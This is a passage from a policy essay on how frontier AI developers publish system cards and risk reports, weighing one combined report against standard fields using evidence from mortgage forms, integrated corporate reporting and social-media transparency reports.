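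OpenAI had disclosed which version of the benchmark it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's document came out. OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easier version might hide an improvement. A "benchmark name" field would help little without another field for the version and how it affects the result.

This study covers only three documents, one type of risk and one season, and the researchers acknowledge that others might rate the documents differently. Their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time, so the gaps may be smaller now.

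In *Evaluation Cards*, a much broader survey, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that basic information was still missing. In 96.5 percent of cases, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as how the evaluators had prompted the model. For 98.2 percent of model and benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a result, so readers could not check it against another. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold about half the time.

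Developers' own reports had the largest gaps. Among results that both a developer and an outsider reported, the outsiders' reports had 16.6 percent of the fields needed to repeat the test filled in, and the developers' reports had none. However, most of the 5,816 models are well short of the frontier. Volunteers also help maintain the database the results come from, so a blank field may sometimes mean that a contributor didn't copy a detail the developer had published.

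Reuel and colleagues built a website that adds context to these results without requiring developers to write new documents. It treats "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as names for the same model, and links each score to the exact benchmark, subset and scoring method. For example, the site shows that GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark. The site has one view for researchers and another for policymakers, so readers who need different amounts of detail can use the same records.

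Standard fields are less useful when companies run different tests. Mowshowitz would like each leading developer to run every safety test that any of them runs. For example, the GPT-5.5 card reports a score of 96.3 percent for resistance to prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to hijack a model, down from 99.8 percent for GPT-5.4. Mowshowitz found the 99.8 percent figure too good for a realistic test and wrote that OpenAI hadn't described exactly what it measured. For context, he used a GPT-5.4 score from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. He would have needed Anthropic's document whether OpenAI combined or separated its own.

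### What AI assistants change

AI assistants make the number of documents less important, because a reader can ask an assistant to search a policy, a system card and a Risk Report together and explain the results in plain language. The agent in the Index study used a model from 2025, so current assistants may also be better at the close reading that it did poorly. Nobody appears to have tested whether an assistant helps people understand a frontier system card.

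An AI assistant can't recover facts that a company never published, such as the example questions missing from all three documents in the STREAM comparison or the settings that developers left out of their results. It can help readers notice gaps by checking a document against a list, but companies can ignore those gaps as easily as before.

Readers also have to check an assistant's answers. The Index team had experts to reject the irrelevant passages its agent found. A customer or journalist who relies on an assistant because the document is too technical will be less able to recognize such passages. The assistant may also come from the company whose claims the reader wants to check, which may create a conflict of interest. The Index team used Claude to search for information about several companies, including Claude's developer, Anthropic, but the team's researchers reviewed the findings.

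AI assistants would have to infer less if companies used the same labels, dates and version numbers in all their documents. Their spread therefore weakens the case for a single combined document and strengthens the case for standard fields.

### Number of documents or standard fields?

Only two of these findings directly concern the number of documents, and both give some support to having fewer. Analysts misunderstood a model partly because its documentation was split between two cards, and the Index researchers overlooked facts scattered across companies' websites. But the second finding is a weak argument for an integrated report, because many of the scattered facts were about subjects that a report on capability, risk and governance might not cover, such as usage policies and the products that use a model.

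The experiments with short cards and reports are about length and design. They could even be evidence against a single report if merging the documents made it longer, unless the company also wrote a good summary.

The 947 section names, the gaps in the chemical and biological tests, and the missing test settings are reasons to use standard fields. A company could fix its share of these problems in the documents it already publishes.

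## What happened when other fields combined their disclosures?

Other industries have more experience than AI developers with combining disclosure documents. The US government combined overlapping mortgage forms and tested the new versions on hundreds of people. South African companies have published integrated reports for more than a decade, and internet companies began publishing regular transparency reports in 2010. In each case, other things changed along with the number of documents, which limits what anyone can conclude about combining them.

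### Mortgage forms in the United States

Until 2015, federal law generally required lenders to give mortgage applicants two forms. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 required one that set out the cost of credit, and the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974 required another that estimated the cost of completing the transaction. Borrowers received two more forms shortly before signing. In 1996 Congress told two agencies to propose a single form, but they concluded that they needed new legislation first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisiting Mortgage Loan Disclosures Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and told it to combine the forms.

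The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reduced four mortgage disclosure forms to two by merging those that borrowers received at the same time. Lenders now provide a Loan Estimate after a borrower applies and a Closing Disclosure before the borrower signs, in similar layouts that make changes easier to see. A frontier developer that followed this example would combine everything it publishes at a release but keep its safety policy as a separate document.

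Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) describes an experiment comparing the old and new forms. The 858 participants came from 20 areas around the country. About half had bought or refinanced a home in the past five years, and the rest intended to within two years. The researchers gave 428 people the old forms and 430 the new ones, all for loans from fictitious banks. In a supervised session of about an hour, participants chose between two loans and explained why, then did four tasks with right and wrong answers.

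| Task | Correct answers, old separate forms | Correct answers, new combined forms |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two loan offers | 57.3% | 81.4% |
| Answer questions about one offer | 70.0% | 80.5% |
| Compare an offer with the final terms | 54.9% | 69.0% |
| Answer questions about the final terms | 42.1% | 68.5% |
| All 39 questions | 59.3% | 76.2% |

People with the new forms also gave slightly more reasons for their choice of loan, an average of 3.09 against 2.68 with the old forms. The overall advantage was similar for experienced and inexperienced borrowers and for easier and harder loans. Kleimann Communication Group had helped design the new forms and the Bureau's team developed the questions, so both had an interest in the result, but fixed answer keys left little room for generous marking.

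### Was it the combining or the redesign?

The experiment can't separate the effect of combining the forms from the effect of redesigning them, because it had only two groups and the new forms also differed from the old ones in wording, order, layout and content. Kleimann Communication Group and the Bureau had already tested the designs with consumers in ten rounds. An article published by STC, a professional society for technical communicators, describes a second series of seven rounds, in English and Spanish, which partly overlapped with the experiment. A third group using redesigned but separate forms would have shown how much of the improvement came from combining them.

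An earlier government experiment has the same limitation. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) tested a three-page combined form on 819 recent borrowers in 12 places. The form significantly improved borrowers' recognition of loan costs, especially for complex loans. But they designed it from scratch, leaving out figures they considered confusing and replacing an itemised list of two to three dozen settlement costs with a total.

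The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Integrated Mortgage Disclosures Under the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (Regulation X)* (2020) reports that 99.1 percent of people with the new Loan Estimate could identify the loan amount, compared with 60.5 percent with the old forms. One of the old forms gave the loan amount, and the other gave the "amount financed", a legally defined figure that is often different. Few of the borrowers Lacko and Pappalardo interviewed understood the amount financed, and some people in the later experiment probably copied the wrong number. Merging the forms made the conflict obvious to the designers, but they could also have fixed it by removing the confusing figure from the separate form.

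Shorter forms explain only part of the improvement. The old application forms had five pages in total, and the Loan Estimate has three. But accuracy rose most at the closing stage, where the new form has five pages, the same total as the old ones. The Bureau wrote in *A final rule that makes mortgage disclosure better for consumers* that reducing the page count while increasing confusion would have been wrong.

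Combining disclosures can also confuse readers. When researchers asked for the estimated settlement charges, 86.2 percent of people with the old forms answered correctly, but only 46.3 percent of people with the new one did. The new form put these charges in the same section as the total cash a borrower would need. The Bureau put the two figures on separate lines in the final version, but in 2020 it still had no evidence on whether this helped people identify the charges. Readers of a combined AI report could make a similar mistake if it listed a model's risk before and after safeguards side by side.

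Most questions tested whether people could find or compare particular facts. Three questions about the Loan Estimate used wording that wasn't on the form, so people had to understand the terms to answer. Average accuracy on these rose from 60.1 to 66.4 percent, but the improvement came from a single question about the first monthly payment. People did much better on a similar question about the Closing Disclosure. Even so, the experiment is better evidence about finding facts than about following an argument, and an outsider checking a frontier developer's risk judgement has to do both.

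### What changed for real borrowers

The effects outside the laboratory look smaller. In a national survey, borrowers who received the Loan Estimate were 1.9 percentage points more likely than earlier borrowers to call their form easy to understand, after adjustment for differences between borrowers and loans. There was little room for improvement, since 89 percent had already said this about the old form. Borrowers who received the Loan Estimate were also 5.7 points more likely to say that their form contained valuable information. But among borrowers with an adjustable-rate mortgage, those who received the Loan Estimate were less likely to say, when asked, that they had one.

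Loan officers were less positive about the Loan Estimate. Of the 184 who answered the Bureau's survey, 41 percent thought it confused consumers more than the old forms had, and 29 percent thought it confused them less. The loan officers had volunteered for the survey and were recalling forms from more than four years earlier, so their answers are weak evidence about borrowers. But the answers are a reason not to assume that people understood the new forms as well at a lender's office as they did in testing.

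*The Futility of Cost Benefit Analysis in Financial Disclosure Regulation*, by the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014), makes a broader objection. It praises the new form but points out that the Bureau tested it in isolation. A borrower may receive as many as fifty disclosures for a simple mortgage, in a stack of more than 100 pages. Each one takes attention away from the others, and no agency can abolish the disclosures that another requires.

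This objection applies well to frontier AI. Someone who follows several developers has to read policies, release documents and incident reports from all of them, and new laws are adding more. Even if one company merged all its documents, that person would still have the other companies' documents to read. This is a reason to have fewer documents overall, but it also suggests that a format will look better in an experiment than in ordinary use.

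Combining the forms was expensive for the companies that produced them. The median lender in the Bureau's survey put the one-time cost at about $146 per mortgage made in 2015, mainly for computer systems, policies and training. The Bureau had expected almost no continuing cost for the companies that handle closings, but their median estimate was an extra $100 per closing. The companies gave these estimates voluntarily and years later, but they are still a reason not to assume that a combined report would soon save AI developers work.

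### Corporate integrated reporting

Companies have tried to combine different kinds of information in a single argument, which is closer to what an integrated AI report would do. A corporate integrated report covers financial results, strategy, governance and the company's effects on society and the environment.

South Africa went furthest in making integrated reports normal practice. Since 2010, the Johannesburg Stock Exchange has required listed companies to apply the King III governance code, which calls for an integrated report, or explain why they haven't. This "apply or explain" rule left some details of the contents open and let a company decline to produce a report if it disclosed its reasons, though researchers usually describe integrated reporting there as mandatory.

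*The Economic Consequences Associated with Integrated Report Quality* (Barth, Cahan and colleagues, 2017) used data from the accounting firm EY to measure the quality of South African companies' integrated reports and compared it with the companies' stock market and internal results.

| Measure | Relation to a better integrated report |
|---|---|
| Liquidity (how easily investors can trade the shares) | Higher |
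| Cost of capital | None found |
| Expected future cash flows | Higher |
| Actual future operating cash flows | Higher |
| Investing too much or too little | Less |
| Accuracy of analysts' target prices | No improvement found |

This pattern suggests the benefits came at least partly from better decisions inside the companies. Preparing an integrated report may force departments to share information and notice conflicts, much as some organisations found when they filled in the Hiroshima questionnaire. Outsiders may have benefited too, since other South African studies have found that analysts' forecasts tend to be more accurate when reports follow the international framework more closely.

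But well-run companies may write better reports and would also be likely to invest sensibly and earn more, whatever format they used. In a summary for IFAC, the international federation of accountants, the researchers say they controlled for accounting quality, the overall quality of disclosure, and whether the company also issued a separate report on social responsibility. These controls weaken the objection but can't remove it, because good management affects many things that no researcher measures. The working paper by Barth and colleagues also acknowledges funding from a professional body for management accountants, whose members might benefit from demand for such reports.

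Another problem with applying these results to AI is that the researchers compared good integrated reports with poor ones, not with separate documents. The same is true of research described in UNSW BusinessThink's *Integrated thinking pays off*, which found that companies with better strategic reports had more liquid shares and a lower cost of capital. Strategic reports cover a company's business model, strategy and main risks alongside its financial results. Both studies give a developer much more reason to write an integrated report well than to choose that format.

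Experiments with investors test the choice more directly, and their results are less favourable to combining. In *The Influence of Corporate Social Responsibility Measures on Investors’ Judgments*, Bucaro, Jackson and Lill (2019) found that investors made less use of social responsibility measures when these appeared with financial figures in a single report than when they appeared in a separate one. Supporters of integration had expected the measures to seem more relevant next to financial figures. Prompting investors to think about social responsibility made the measures more influential.

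Other experiments have found the same pattern. One also suggests that investors make more use of social information when the company explains its strategy and how social performance affects financial performance. Putting two subjects in one document may therefore make readers neglect one of them unless the author connects the two. In frontier AI, readers of a combined report might concentrate on impressive capability scores and neglect safety. Nobody has tested this, and a specialist looking for dangers may read quite differently from an investor valuing a company.

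The idea of integrated reporting has continued, alongside a stronger push to standardise what companies disclose. The International Integrated Reporting Council published its international framework in 2013 and merged with another standards body in 2021. The IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting standards, absorbed the merged organisation in 2022. The foundation still supports the framework but has put much of its effort into new sustainability standards, which specify what companies should disclose and require them to connect this information to their financial statements.

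### Social media transparency reports

The history of social media is more useful for judging whether voluntary reporting lasts. In 2010 Google began publishing figures on government requests to remove content or hand over user information. Its first report covered more than 1,200 requests from 36 jurisdictions, according to Bommasani and colleagues. LinkedIn, Microsoft and Twitter soon published their own reports. Many more companies followed in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed how US intelligence agencies collected data.

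Access Now, a digital rights group, counted six companies that produced reports in 2012 and more than 60 in 2015. By its count, 88 technology companies had published at least one by 2021. The reports also covered more subjects over time, including removals under copyright law. In 2015 the online marketplace Etsy became the first platform to report how it enforced its own rules. By 2021 some companies' reports included downloadable data.

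No law required companies to report well, but outside pressure contributed to these improvements. Campaign groups ranked companies on their openness, and high scorers such as Apple publicised their results. Twitter revised its reports after two research organisations published a toolkit of good practice.

New voluntary reporting by major platforms has fallen steeply since 2021, and Bommasani and colleagues cite X, formerly Twitter, as one company that stopped updating its transparency site. The total of 88 can't show this decline because it would still include companies that had stopped reporting. Similarly, the recent growth in Hiroshima reports doesn't show that companies will keep reporting once public attention or their own priorities change.

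The reports had weaknesses even at their peak. Most companies used broadly similar sections, but each decided what to count and how. The number of removed posts, for example, depends on what a platform treats as a post, a violation and a removal, so two companies' figures might not be comparable. Outsiders rarely had enough access to check the figures. Bommasani and colleagues drew partly on these failures for their six principles for AI reports.

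The EU's Digital Services Act shifted decisions about what platforms disclose from the companies to the EU. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish transparency reports twice a year, assess their risks periodically, publish audit reports and give researchers access to data. In November 2024, the European Commission adopted common templates to standardise the reported figures and, in several cases, how platforms calculate them.

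The nineteen platforms that reported in the first round had to disclose their enforcement error rates, the median time they took to act, and the number of content moderators they had for each language. X reported more than 2,000 moderators who were primary speakers of English, but no more than two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch, Hebrew, Italian, Latvian and Polish. X had let its voluntary reporting lapse, but it published these unflattering figures when a law required them.

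That example applies well to frontier AI, where companies also choose many of their own measures and can abandon voluntary schemes. It supports mandatory fields much more than a single report, since the Act requires several kinds of disclosure, including separate audit reports and public databases of advertisements. Lawmakers would find it harder to write equally precise rules for the most important AI risks, because the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon is harder to specify than a count of moderators.

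### How similar are these cases to frontier AI?

| | Mortgage forms | Corporate integrated reports | Social media reports | Frontier AI documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Borrowers, often with little expertise | Mainly investors and analysts | Users, campaigners, advertisers and researchers | Specialists, regulators, customers, journalists and the public |
| Length | Three pages at application, five at closing | Varies | Varies; some include data files | From short model cards to more than 200 pages |
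| Standard measures | Many set by law, such as the annual percentage rate | Strong for financial results, weaker for social effects | Company's choice, until the EU set common ones | Mostly the company's choice |
| Outside checks | Legal limits on how far many estimated costs can change | Auditors check financial statements; checks on social information are often voluntary | Rare for voluntary reports; the EU requires audits of large platforms | Occasional reviews; Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 |

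The mortgage evidence applies most directly to a short summary or shared core. Borrowers looked up a limited set of facts in a few pages, as a customer might look up which version of a model a company tested and when. Investors are a better match for the people who read long risk reports, since many have training and are paid to read. Their experience suggests that expert readers may not give equal attention to everything in a document.

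Standard measures made the mortgage experiments possible. A loan has one interest rate in its first year, so researchers could mark an answer right or wrong. A rating such as "low" for catastrophic risk has no agreed correct answer. Researchers could still test whether people find the correct model version, threshold and date. But before researchers could test whether people judge the risk well, experts would have to agree on what the evidence supports.

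Combining documents can mislead readers about which parts outsiders have audited. In one experiment, more investors wrongly believed that someone had independently checked the social responsibility information when it appeared inside a financial report. Readers could easily make a similar mistake with frontier AI. METR reviewed only the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report, but a reader who saw METR's name at the front of a combined report might think the review also covered the biological weapons section. A company that combines its documents should therefore state in each section what outsiders have checked.
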